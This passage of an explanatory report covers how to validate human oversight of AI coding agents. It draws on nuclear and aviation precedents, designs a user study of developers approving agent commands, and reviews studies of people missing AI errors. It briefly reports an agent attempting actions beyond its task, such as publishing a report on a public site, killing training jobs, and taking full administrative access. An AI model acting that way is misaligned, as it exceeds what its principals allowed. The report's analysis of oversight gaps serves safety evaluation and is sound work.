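Those first two crews completed only six runs between them. If the runs were independent, a crew that failed one run in ten would still complete six in a row about 53% of the time. The result is good evidence against a flaw that would cause most crews to fail, but weak evidence about occasional lapses.

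NuScale did not need the tests to show more than that, because its safety case relies mostly on the plant itself and very little on its operators. According to the NRC, the analysis of design-basis accidents relies on no operator actions. The risk assessment identified only two operator actions as important, and operators in the tests performed both within the assumed times.

### The pilot response Boeing assumed

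Aircraft makers also credit human actions. When they judge how severe the effects of each possible failure would be, they may assume that pilots will recognise and correct the failure within a set time. A favourable assumption can put a failure in a milder category, which requires less protection in the design.

Boeing made such an assumption about MCAS, software on the 737 MAX that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. The original version relied on a single sensor at a time. Boeing classified unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would promptly recognise the movement and counter it. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had assumed a response within four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots had taken more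 than 10 seconds and found the result catastrophic.

False sensor readings activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

In a September 2019 report, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the movement of the aircraft's tail surface but not the sensor failure that could cause it. In the accidents, that failure also set off a vibrating control column, which warns of a stall, and alerts about unreliable speed and altitude readings. The accident crews had to find the problem among several competing warnings instead of the one clear symptom that Boeing's test pilots had faced, and they did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

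The NTSB recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) require Boeing to reassess the 737 MAX, taking into account all the alerts that could accompany a failure. It recommended the same for other airliners whose safety assessments relied on prompt pilot action. It also asked the FAA to work with human factors experts to develop sound methods for validating assumptions about pilots, and to make them part of certification.

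For the 737 MAX itself, the FAA required changes before it allowed flights to resume in November 2020. The changes to MCAS reduced the demands on pilots. It now compares two sensors, does not activate if they disagree substantially, and can no longer push the nose down repeatedly in response to one event. Pilots need simulator training. The FAA and regulators from Canada, Brazil and the European Union evaluated the procedures and training with airline pilots of varying experience to check whether they could do what was required of them.

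Certification in general has changed more slowly. In August 2024 the FAA issued a new rule on safety assessments for large aircraft, but it mainly addresses hidden equipment failures that leave an aircraft one more fault away from disaster. From 2023 to December 2025, a working group of the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA) made proposals on pilots' response times, the analysis of pilots' errors and the choice of representative pilots for tests.

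### Objections to simulator tests

The small number of crews is the most obvious weakness. O'Hara and colleagues reply that a safety decision should not rest on a single test. If the task analysis, walkthroughs, simulator tests and trials at the finished plant all support the same conclusion, each can compensate for some of the others' weaknesses. This is a good answer for design faults, which several methods have a chance of exposing, but it is less convincing for rare human lapses, because adding a walkthrough to a small simulator test does not show how often people miss something.

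Another objection is that crews may be performing a rehearsed routine. Testers can limit this by keeping the scenarios secret and using different people for trial runs. It also helps if neither the participants nor the testers know what result to expect, though this is hard to arrange with a large simulator. Boeing's case shows that the test must also reproduce all the confusion the failure would cause in service, in addition to making it a surprise.

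Alertness is harder to deal with because operators who enter a simulator know something is about to go wrong, whereas a real crew may wait years for a serious event. O'Hara and colleagues acknowledge that careful procedures can reduce this difference but not remove it.

Decisions in a simulator also have no real consequences. During an incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1985, an operator did not start an emergency cooling method that the procedures called for. The method would have released radioactive water into the containment building and led to a long shutdown for cleaning. A crew in a simulator has no such reason to hesitate.

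Test pilots expect failures and handle them for a living, so their response times may be a poor guide to those of a tired airline crew. Unrepresentative participants are a simpler problem to fix, because a regulator can require ordinary pilots, as the NRC requires people who normally perform the action. The applicant then has to recruit enough of them to include some who are less able.

### What carries over to AI

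AI developers could adopt much of this procedure unchanged. They can list the failures they expect people to stop, compare the time available with the time required, and ask a separate team to check the estimates. They can set the pass criteria in advance and apply them to the slowest participant as well as the average. If people fail the test, developers can redesign the task or automate the protection.

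The cue is harder to reproduce. A reactor operator usually has an alarm or a changing instrument to respond to, and the NRC measures time from when that cue appears. In the running example, a dangerous command arrives as an ordinary approval prompt among tens of thousands of harmless ones. Time margins are of little use if the developer never realises that a response is needed.

Nuclear analysts can also list credited actions in advance because they know a lot about how a plant can fail. A coding agent can cause damage in ways that nobody has listed. Sampling unusual scenarios helps, as it does in a control room, but success on the sampled failures is weaker evidence about the other failures when those could be almost anything.

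Nuclear operators use written procedures for credited actions and train for their particular plant, whereas the developers in the example have no agreed procedure for judging a command. If a company tests only developers who have just completed a training course, it would have to give everyone else the same training or limit its claim to developers who have had it.

Plants also change slowly enough for the results of long tests to stay relevant. NuScale commissioned its simulator in 2012 and submitted its validation results in March 2019, but an AI company may replace its model several times in a year. The NRC reviews plant changes that affect people's roles, tasks or workload if they could be significant for safety. By that standard, a coding agent that began proposing longer commands, or ten times as many, would need a new assessment even if its approval screen looked the same.

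These differences favour a narrow claim. The company could choose a few actions, such as deleting a live database or publishing customer records, and have software recognise them before they run. The software would then hold the action and show a distinctive alert, and developers would respond by following a short written procedure. The company could validate their response to these alerts much as a nuclear plant validates a credited action. It would claim no credit for the developers' ability to spot anything else.

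## Designing a user study under realistic workload

In the running example, a company claims that its developers refuse at least 95% of the dangerous actions its coding agent proposes. A user study can test this claim, but the result depends heavily on the study's design. Developers who know they are looking for dangerous actions, have nothing else to do and see an obvious one every few minutes will probably catch far more of them than they would in an ordinary week.

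### Who takes part

The claim covers all 1,000 developers who use the agent, so the best sample is a random draw from the staff list. Volunteers are easier to recruit, but they probably take more interest in coding agents than their colleagues, and security specialists know more about dangerous commands. Either group would tend to raise the measured catch rate.

Paid outside testers are more likely to lower the measured catch rate. They are quick to hire and will not have heard about the study from colleagues, but they do not know the code and have little reason to protect it. Some will also rush. The survey in *From Delegation to Action Approval* offered respondents $6 and received 583 submissions. The researchers kept only 203, and they rejected 251 of the others because the respondents had finished too fast.

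Choosing developers known for careful work would not guarantee careful approvals. In that survey, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did so more often than those who did not. The freedom developers gave their agents also varied more between people than between activities, which is a reason to test many people with a few dangerous prompts each.

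### What participants know

Researchers can tell participants to watch for dangerous commands. This is easy to arrange, involves no deception, and shows whether developers recognise danger when they look for it. It will overstate how often they notice danger while thinking about something else. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes an online game in which players had to judge an agent's commands and missed about a third of the threats. Anthropic's paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what, missed most of theirs. The participants and commands also differed, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the warning.

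People may also behave differently because someone is watching. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which video recording improved people's detection of targets overall. Testers can reduce this effect by relying on the logs the agent already keeps instead of a camera or an observer in the room.

Complete secrecy would be more realistic still, but people should be able to decide whether to take part in research. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) used a compromise in their study of breast cancer screening, *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*. They obtained written consent from 14 radiologists, then slipped test mammograms into the radiologists' normal work. A radiologist learned that a case was a test only when trying to file a final abnormal report. The company could likewise ask developers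 to join a study of how they work with the agent, tell them it will withhold some details until the end, and then explain everything. Some participants may guess the purpose, which would raise the catch rate a little.

### Which failures they meet

Testers can take dangerous prompts from incident logs, generate them with an AI model or ask experts to write them.

Real incidents make good test prompts because the danger grows out of an ordinary request. Anthropic describes three that its automatic check stopped inside the company. After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. In a long session, it tried to kill processes on a scale that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. When asked to set up read-only access to billing, it tried to use a role with full administrative control. However, incident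 logs contain only failures that somebody or something detected. If people reported most of them, the test will over-represent failures that people can notice.

A model can easily produce hundreds of variations, but they may not resemble what the agent does in practice. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding work and test the automatic check on them. Anthropic warned that the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, and that the check's miss rate on them was not its miss rate on real traffic. People may also find exaggerated malice easier to spot.

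Experts can write cases for severe failures that have not happened yet and vary their difficulty. But they may fall back on textbook examples, such as a command that erases a disk, which most developers have been warned about.

The mix of easy and hard cases in a test can decide its result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers catch 98% of blatant failures and 60% of subtle ones, and that 80% of the agent's real failures are subtle. The true catch rate is then about 68%. A test with equal numbers of each would give 79%. A test with only blatant failures would give 98%, and the company's claim would pass. Difficulty also matters for AI reviewers. In a test reported in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), researchers inserted errors of graded severity into scientific papers, and almost every AI system caught more of the errors as they went from subtle to blatant.

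Testers should judge how hard cases are by trying them on developers rather than asking an AI model, because people and models may find different things difficult. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Every AI system missed the same seven, all of them omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of adding a mistake. Physicians seem not to share this weakness. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which they caught omissions in AI-drafted messages about as often as they caught objective errors. The company should include omissions in its study, such as a database update without the condition that limits it to one customer.

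The study also has to check that each planted prompt is dangerous for the person who sees it. One prompt in the game described on scalex.dev concerned a shell configuration file. Letting an agent read that file exposes passwords if the developer stores them there. If the developer keeps them elsewhere, the risk is much lower, and it would be wrong to score an approval as a miss.

A planted prompt must not stand out for any reason other than its danger. Evans and colleagues gave their test mammograms fictitious names, dates of birth and request numbers, and no radiologist reported recognising one as planted. In the company's study, the dangerous command should fit the developer's current task and use the agent's normal wording. If a request to delete a customer database appears while the developer is fixing a web page, the developer may recognise it as a test because it has nothing to do with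 the task.

### How often failures occur

Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated the prevalence effect by having people search displays for a target. When they reduced the share of displays that contained a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

Evans and colleagues looked for the same effect in experts at work. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, to a hospital's screening service, slowly enough that only about 1% of all the cases in the service showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of the radiologists read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours, in which half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic, and at least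 one of them found each of the other eight.

Besides the difference in prevalence between the two settings, the readers in the laboratory knew they were in an experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the gap, since patients who appear real should motivate radiologists more than a test does. They could not have separated the effects of prevalence and awareness by raising prevalence in the clinic to 50%, because the radiologists would have noticed immediately. The distinction matters less for designing a user study, because an ordinary laboratory test combines high prevalence with awareness of being tested, and on this evidence the combination can make people look much better than they are at work.

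The rarity of each kind of target also affects detection. In a mobile game about airport security, players looked for 78 types of forbidden item. Their detection rate was 92% for types that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% for types that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

At the running example's rate of one dangerous prompt in 50,000, a study would need 12 million prompts to include 240 dangerous ones, which is a year's work for the whole company. The testers therefore have to use a higher share of dangerous prompts than occurs in real work, which will probably inflate the catch rate.

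The company can limit how much planted prompts change developers' expectations by giving each person only a few. When the first one appears, a developer's expectations still come from months of harmless prompts. A second is a less realistic test, especially if it resembles the first. Becker and colleagues had students search for a letter that appeared in 10% of displays. Adding displays with known targets, followed by feedback, raised the overall share to 25% and improved detection of the ordinary targets. When students searched for two different letters, the benefit for each letter depended on how often the added displays contained that letter. The company should therefore give each developer two different kinds of dangerous prompt.

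Training just before the test can cause the same problem. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which airport screeners examined five sets of bags, the fourth full of threats. They did better on that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, where threats were rare again. A morning course full of dangerous commands could similarly improve developers' performance in an afternoon test. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* notes that expectations from instructions affect search differently from expectations from experience, so telling participants that danger is rare does not reliably correct the problem.

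*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a larger prevalence effect when participants learned after every trial whether they had been right. Presumably, being told again and again that nothing was there taught them to expect nothing. Developers seldom receive such confirmation, so a study that provided it could underestimate their catch rate.

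### How busy they are and how long they work

The cheapest study would have participants do nothing but answer prompts. They could answer hundreds in an afternoon, but they would give the prompts far more attention than someone who is also trying to finish a feature. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research and concluded that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, and that practice alone does not fix this. Participants should therefore have their own work to do, but the workload should not be too heavy. The company's claim is based on about 50 prompts a day, so a study with 500 a day would probably underestimate the catch rate.

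Attention also declines over time. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth found that people watching for brief, occasional signals detected fewer of them after the first half hour. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review, reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, while urging people to pay attention had no effect.

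How quickly attention declines depends on the task. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) describes a task in which people watch a stream of images and respond when one stays on screen slightly longer than the rest. Their performance drops within three minutes. Developers do not stare continuously at prompts, so neither three minutes nor half an hour is a safe guide to when their attention will decline. It is best to make sessions as long as real working days and to place dangerous prompts both early and late. A one-hour session would probably overstate the catch rate, and so would interrupting people every hour to ask how alert they feel. Ordinary meetings and coffee breaks should stay, because they are part of the job.

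### What the AI shows them

People may check less when a machine appears to be checking for them. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick demonstrated this automation bias in a simulated flight task in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Some participants had a computer aid that was usually right about when something needed their attention, and others had only the instruments. Participants with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to point out, while those without it missed 3% of them. Participants with the aid also followed its wrong advice when reliable instruments contradicted it.

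Approving a coding agent's action resembles following advice, because the agent has in effect recommended the action by proposing it. The agent in the study should therefore be as reliable and fluent as the one in service. If a clumsy prototype makes several obvious mistakes in the first hour, participants will become suspicious and the catch rate will rise.

The study's approval prompt should also match the real product's. A simplified prompt that shows only the command omits the list of affected files, which might reveal the danger, and the agent's explanation, which might hide it behind a plausible reason, so it is hard to predict whether simplifying would raise or lower the catch rate. Adding a red warning label that the real product lacks would almost certainly raise it. The type of request also seems to matter. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents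 for approval but only 3% of requests for permission to act, so a study of how people review plans would provide little evidence about how they review commands.

### What is at stake

Developers who know that nothing in the study is real have no reason to fear approving a dangerous command, which would tend to lower the catch rate. They may also have no deadline, so refusing a command wouldn't make them late. This would tend to increase both catches and false alarms. We can't assume that these effects will cancel out.

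Paying a bonus for every catch would restore some of the stakes, but only for catching failures. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes experiments in which unequal rewards helped people find rare targets, though prevalence had a stronger effect than reward. The study should pay developers for refusing dangerous commands only if the company does so in normal work. It is better to give participants work that already matters to them, with its usual deadlines.

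### What to measure

A failure counts as caught only if the developer's refusal prevents the damage. An agent whose first command is refused may try to do the same thing another way, and the developer may approve the second attempt. Testers can check for this by letting dangerous commands run on a disposable copy of the company's systems and seeing whether the data survives.

Researchers should record how long developers take to answer each prompt, including those they approve. For a dangerous prompt, the answer time shows how quickly developers notice the danger. If someone approves a command and then stops the agent, it also shows whether the stop came too late. For routine prompts, the times show whether developers spend close to the 30 seconds that a proper review might need.

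Identifying false alarms requires some judgement, because a developer may refuse a harmless command that is badly written or that no longer fits the plan. Two people who do not know whose decisions they are judging should classify each refusal of a routine prompt, using a definition of a false alarm fixed in advance.

Catches and false alarms together make it possible to separate two things that the catch rate mixes up. Signal detection theory, a way of analysing decisions under uncertainty, calls them sensitivity and response criterion. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell dangerous prompts from acceptable ones. The criterion is how much evidence of danger the person needs before refusing. If H is the catch rate and F is the false alarm rate, the standard formulas are:

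d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here d′ is sensitivity, c is the criterion, and z converts a percentage into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(1%) is about −2.33. A high c means the person is reluctant to refuse.

Suppose two reviewers each answer 100 dangerous prompts and 1,000 acceptable ones. The numbers are invented.

| | Ana | Ben |
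|---|---|---|
| Dangerous prompts refused | 50 | 80 |
| Acceptable prompts refused | 10 | 100 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 2.33 | 2.12 |
| Criterion, c | 1.16 | 0.22 |

Ben refuses three times as many prompts as Ana and catches more of the dangerous ones, but he is slightly worse at telling dangerous prompts from acceptable ones. If Ana refused 10% of acceptable prompts, as Ben does, she would catch about 85 dangerous ones with the same sensitivity. The company could help Ana by making refusals less burdensome or explaining how much harm a miss can do. Ben needs better information or training, because refusing even more would mostly produce false alarms.

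The company's target of catching 95% of dangerous prompts with false alarms on 1% of acceptable ones is demanding, since it requires a d′ of about 3.97. In an early experiment described by Klein and Feltmate, where people watched a moving clock hand to detect brief pauses, d′ ranged from 1.0 to 3.0. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the company should not expect to reach 3.97 with subtle failures.

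Most evidence suggests that rarity changes the criterion. Caruso and colleagues found that it moved towards "nothing there" by about 1.8 standard deviations when targets were rare, while sensitivity hardly changed. The smaller studies in their collection reported larger shifts, so the true shift may be smaller. In the mammogram study, estimated sensitivity was also lower in the clinic, with a d′ of about 1.4 compared with 1.8 in the laboratory. False alarm rates were 20% and 27% respectively. But pooling readers with different habits can distort such figures, and the difference in false alarms was not statistically significant.

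Mind wandering is another, simpler explanation for many misses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people complete 1,420 searches each, with targets in either 10% or 50% of displays. After a quarter of the searches, they asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the prevalence effect. Klein and Feltmate point out that someone who has stopped paying attention catches fewer targets and raises fewer false alarms, which can look like a cautious criterion combined with lower sensitivity. Warning developers about the consequences of misses would do little to help if they are not reading the prompts.

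The company may not be able to tell a fall in sensitivity (d′) from a shift in the criterion (c). Skinner and Giesbrecht note that the two look the same when false alarms are already close to zero, and developers who approve nearly everything raise almost no false alarms. The pass criteria should therefore use the catch rate and the false alarm rate, with d′ and c used only to help diagnose the results.

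### Comparison groups

A catch rate doesn't show how much harm the reviewers prevented, because some planted commands may do no damage even if approved. The agent may lack the necessary permissions, or the system may refuse the command. If 40 of 240 planted commands would have failed anyway, reviewers prevented no harm by rejecting those 40. Testers can identify the harmless commands by running the full set without reviewers, and replace them before the study begins. This check needs no participants.

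An automated check should receive the same dangerous and routine prompts as the developers. Using identical prompts shows which failures each misses and which catches more. If developers and software each catch 90% of failures, only 1% get past both when their misses are independent, but 10% do when they miss the same failures. Litvak found that the best AI system caught 71 of the 100 planted errors and that all the systems together caught 93, so their misses only partly overlapped. Testers would have to measure the overlap between the developers' misses and the software's in the same way.

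The company needs a group working without AI only if its safety case claims that the agent and its reviewers are safer than people working alone. Dangerous actions are so rare that counting natural accidents would take too long, so testers could put unaided developers in the same situations as the agent. For example, they could make an upload fail and count how many developers publish the report on a public site instead.

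### A protocol for the coding agent

The company could put these choices together as follows. All the numbers are invented.

| Element | Protocol |
|---|---|
| Participants | 120 developers drawn at random from the 1,000, excluding anyone who built the agent or the test |
| What they know | The study concerns how they work with the agent, and the testers will explain some details only at the end |
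| Work | Their own current tasks, with normal deadlines and breaks |
| Sessions | Two full working days, a week apart |
| Routine prompts | About 50 a day per developer, or 12,000 in all |
| Planted prompts | One a day per developer, or 240 in all |
| Display | The same prompt as in normal use: command, explanation and list of files |
| Stakes | Finished code goes into the real project, with no bonus for refusals and no individual results for managers |
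| Comparisons | The planted commands with no review, and an automated check on all the prompts |

The testers prepare 24 dangerous prompts, eight from each of the three sources. A dozen developers from outside the sample first study the prompts carefully, and the testers drop any that these developers do not consider dangerous. The testers then show each remaining prompt to ten participants, giving each participant one prompt that would destroy data and one that would expose it.

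Half the participants meet their first planted prompt early in the first day and their second late in the second day. The other half meet their first late in the first day and their second early in the second day. This gives 120 early prompts and 120 late ones, so the testers can separate any decline in attention over the day from the effect of having already met a planted prompt.

During the sessions, the agent works on copies of the company's databases and servers, but the participants do not know this. Automatic approval is off, so every planted action appears as a prompt. The study therefore does not measure how often dangerous actions run without a developer reviewing them in normal use, which the company has to find from its logs.

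Before the first session, the testers deposit a dated plan with someone outside the project. It defines a catch as a refusal or stop that leaves the data undamaged and unexposed, including after any further attempt by the agent. It also sets two pass criteria:

- Developers catch at least 234 of the 240 planted prompts, or 97.5%.
- They raise false alarms on at most 1% of acceptable routine prompts.

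The first criterion is stricter than 95% because a weaker group could pass by luck. If the true catch rate under these conditions were exactly 95% and the answers were independent, developers would reach 234 only about 4% of the time. But developers with a true catch rate of 97% would pass only about 42% of the time, and a company would have to test more people to improve those odds.

The plan also specifies which participants can be excluded from the results. Psychologists often remove participants who answer implausibly fast, and Dewis and colleagues removed four under such a rule. That makes sense when studying how people search, but in the company's study it would remove developers who approve prompts without reading them, which would raise the catch rate. Participants may be excluded only for events unrelated to their answers, such as a power cut before the planted prompt appeared. The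 testers also may not add participants after seeing a disappointing result.

After everyone has finished, the testers explain the study and show each developer the prompts they missed. If a developer now sees the danger at once, the problem was probably inattention, and fewer prompts or a more distinctive alert might help. If the developer still considers the command safe, the prompt may need to give more information about what the command would do.

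## What studies of people checking AI have found

Researchers have recently measured how well people check coding agents' commands, heart-sound classifications, discharge summaries and other AI output. People caught about nine in ten failures in some tests and about one in twenty in others. The tests differed in the kinds of failure people faced and the evidence they had, so each figure needs to be read alongside the details of its test.

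### Approving a coding agent's commands

The closest study to the running example is the one Anthropic published in August 2026 about Claude Code. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in an environment built for it. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no harm, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

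Of the 1,053 testers, 143 blocked the command, a catch rate of 13.6%, with a margin of error of about plus or minus two percentage points. The automated classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including nearly all of those that people caught.

Testers caught the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it came early in a session and about 5% of the time when it came after 50 or more prompts. The developer in the running example sees 50 prompts in a day. The classifier did equally well throughout, which suggests that the later commands were no harder to recognise. Tiredness or habit could explain the fall, but so could differences between testers. People who approve everything at a glance get through more prompts, so they may have been more common among those who met the dangerous command late. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the command's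 timing at random.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had no data to lose, which probably lowered the catch rate. But the commands were all clearly dangerous, and people would probably catch fewer subtle ones. Knowing about the evaluation could have made some testers more careful and others more eager to finish the coding task.

Each tester met only one dangerous command. This kept testers from learning to expect danger, but it also means the results cannot show how much people differ. Every tester may have had about a one-in-seven chance of catching a dangerous command, or one tester in seven may have read every prompt and would have caught nearly anything, while the others read none. Both would produce a catch rate near 13.6%, but finding the careful readers and giving them the job would solve a company's problem only in the second case. Giving each tester a second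 dangerous command on another day would help distinguish the two.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the study in an announcement that auto mode would become the default for several of its plans, and promoted auto mode there as a way to get more work done. An outside vendor recorded the approvals, which offers some protection against bias, but Anthropic decided what to publish. It gave no false alarm rate from this study for either the testers or the classifier, so readers cannot tell how much harmless work each would have blocked.

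These doubts affect the exact figure more than the general conclusion. To reach the running example's target of 95%, real developers would have to catch seven times as many dangerous commands as the testers did. Knowing the project seems unlikely to make that much difference, since the commands were clearly dangerous.

### Whether experts do better

The testers knew how to code, but the project was new to them. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) instead studied people in their own field, in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. The researchers describe their 48 participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. The rest were 19 residents and 11 experienced doctors.

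Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but edited its advice so that it was wrong about one of the first ten recordings, four of the second ten, five of the third ten and all of the last ten.

In the first block of ten, participants were right 81% of the time, but they would have scored 90% by accepting all the advice. In the last block, all the advice was wrong, so their accuracy of 58% was also their catch rate, compared with 50% for random guessing.

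Half the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the advice, which is a form of cognitive forcing. In theory, people who have already reached a view should compare it with the AI's instead of adopting the AI's. But in the last block, those who judged first caught 52% of the errors, while those who saw the advice first caught 65%. The 95% confidence interval for this 13-point gap, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, is about −2 to 27 percentage points. The trial therefore suggests that judging first had little or no benefit in that block, but it is weak evidence that judging first does harm.

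The accuracy of participants' answers before they saw the advice did not decline significantly over the four blocks, so they had not lost their ability to classify the sounds. But in the last block, anyone who changed an answer to match the AI replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Participants' confidence in their own judgement fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% led people to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI.

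Only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the AI was failing, and only 18 did so when the researchers asked about changes in the system. People can evidently correct individual errors without concluding that the system has broken down. A hospital that expects its doctors to report a malfunction therefore needs different evidence from one that expects them to correct each wrong answer.

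The trial took place in a quiet room, with no patients and no competing duties, and half of the advice was wrong. Errors would probably be harder to catch in real work. The blocks always came in the same order, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the failing AI from that of time. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording. They meant this as an extra sign of malfunction, but it makes that block harder to compare with the others.

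*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports a trial in a children's emergency department that tested doctors during real care, with errors the AI made by itself. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children to summaries assembled from standard templates or drafted by an AI, and analysed 117 cases, 58 of which had AI drafts. Doctors removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements the AI had added, but corrected only six of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly.

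The two catch rates are 82% and 27%, so the combined rate of 55% describes neither kind of error well. The researchers rated none of the discrepancies in the final medical records as seriously consequential. That is reassuring, but with only 58 AI-assisted records, the true rate of serious errors could still be about 5%. The trial also covered only one hospital.

Teachers, too, left errors in place when they had all the information they needed. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student exercise wrongly marked 5 out of 10. The teachers had a list of which of the student's five answers were correct, so they could work out that the fair mark was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI had.

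When the original mark was three points too low, the teachers' own marks differed from the fair mark by an average of 1.4 points if they thought a colleague had given the original mark, and 1.6 points if they thought an AI had. About half of the original error therefore remained. In a regression, the AI label increased the difference from the fair mark by an estimated 0.3 points, or 22%. When the original mark was too high, the label made no significant difference. A test with errors in only one direction could therefore have misrepresented how much teachers defer to AI.

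Younger, more highly educated and more technologically confident teachers deferred most to the AI's harsh marks. An employer might have picked these same people to supervise the AI. The study was a survey with one exercise per teacher and no real students, and teachers may be more careful when a mark affects a real student.

People can differ considerably in how well they match faces. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) describes a study led by David Dobolyi in which nearly 4,000 people took a standard face recognition test. The researchers compared people's judgements of facial similarity with those of six AI systems. The people who scored highest on the test agreed most with the systems.

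A person and a system may agree because they make the same mistake, so agreement does not measure how often people catch errors. Differences in people's ability still matter to anyone who relies on a person to confirm an AI's face matches. Dobolyi recommends measuring how good each person is at the task, as one would for an AI model. People may also need to be tested on the specific system they will check, because agreement sometimes differed between Black and white faces, and this difference varied by system.

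### How AI help can reduce catches

Developers could try to make checking easier by giving overseers an AI assistant. Shi, Christ and colleagues tested this on 3,957 items in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026). The tasks included judging whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, and whether a factual answer was right. Sampura Research led the study, with co-authors from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities, including Stanford.

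The researchers recruited 416 people online and collected 35,613 judgements. For each item, three people answered unaided, three with help from Claude Sonnet 4.6, and three with help from Gemini 3 Flash. Sonnet offered up to three possible answers, each with a short reason. Gemini divided the question into smaller ones and answered those it was confident about. The researchers counted the most common answer in each group of three as that group's answer.

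They also had both models answer every item alone, and then looked at how people did on the items that the models got wrong. Unaided groups answered 36.7% of Sonnet's errors correctly, while groups with Sonnet's help answered only 20.6% correctly. Overall accuracy barely moved, from 62.5% to 61.7%. The published percentages work out to roughly these numbers per 1,000 items:

| | Items | Correct without help | Correct with Sonnet's help |
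|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet wrong | 347 | 127 | 72 |
| Sonnet right | 653 | 498 | 545 |
| Total | 1,000 | 625 | 617 |

With Sonnet's help, people corrected about 55 fewer of its errors but agreed with about 47 more of its right answers. Similarly, with Gemini's help, the share of its errors that people caught fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, although overall accuracy rose to 64.5%.

People often passed over a right answer that Sonnet had listed. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another on its list was right, only 11% of people who chose from the list picked the right answer in the deception task. In a task about which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred, 16% did. Sonnet's ranking was hidden and the order was random, so people were not just choosing the first answer or the one with the highest score. Sonnet may have given more persuasive reasons for its preferred answer.

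One item shows how AI help could mislead people. A user had asked whether music could have bad effects on hormones, and people had to choose between two nearly identical replies. One ended with a question about a film the user had seen. All three people without AI help preferred that reply, as the original user had. Both AI assistants criticized the mention of the film as irrelevant, and all six people with AI help chose the other reply. The film may have been relevant to the earlier conversation, which neither the people nor the assistants could see.

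The 36.7% and 20.6% are not quite catch rates. Unaided people never saw the AI's answer, so they had nothing to reject. People with help saw advice that may have differed from the answer the model gave on its own. The group votes also overstate how well a single reviewer would do. On questions about cultural knowledge, unaided groups were right 71% of the time, compared with 60% for unaided individuals.

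The researchers recruited people for the three conditions in separate rounds and had no record of random assignment, so they describe the comparison as observational. The assistants could not search the web, unlike the models that answered the factual questions on their own. This may help explain why Sonnet's help reduced people's accuracy on one set of those questions by 26 points. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when to treat groups of people differently.

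Shi and colleagues found two errors in their own data that could also distort similar tests. On one dataset, old records had given the unaided groups about seven answers per question, compared with about three for the others. This made unaided people look better, because larger groups vote more accurately. On another, the software had discarded 26% of the unaided answers because of their format, but almost none of the answers from people with Gemini's help, which made unaided people look worse. The researchers corrected both errors before calculating the results above.

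### Why average accuracy can hide misses

Let p be the share of cases in which the AI is right, a the share of those cases in which the person is also right, and c the catch rate. If a catch means giving the right answer when the AI is wrong, then

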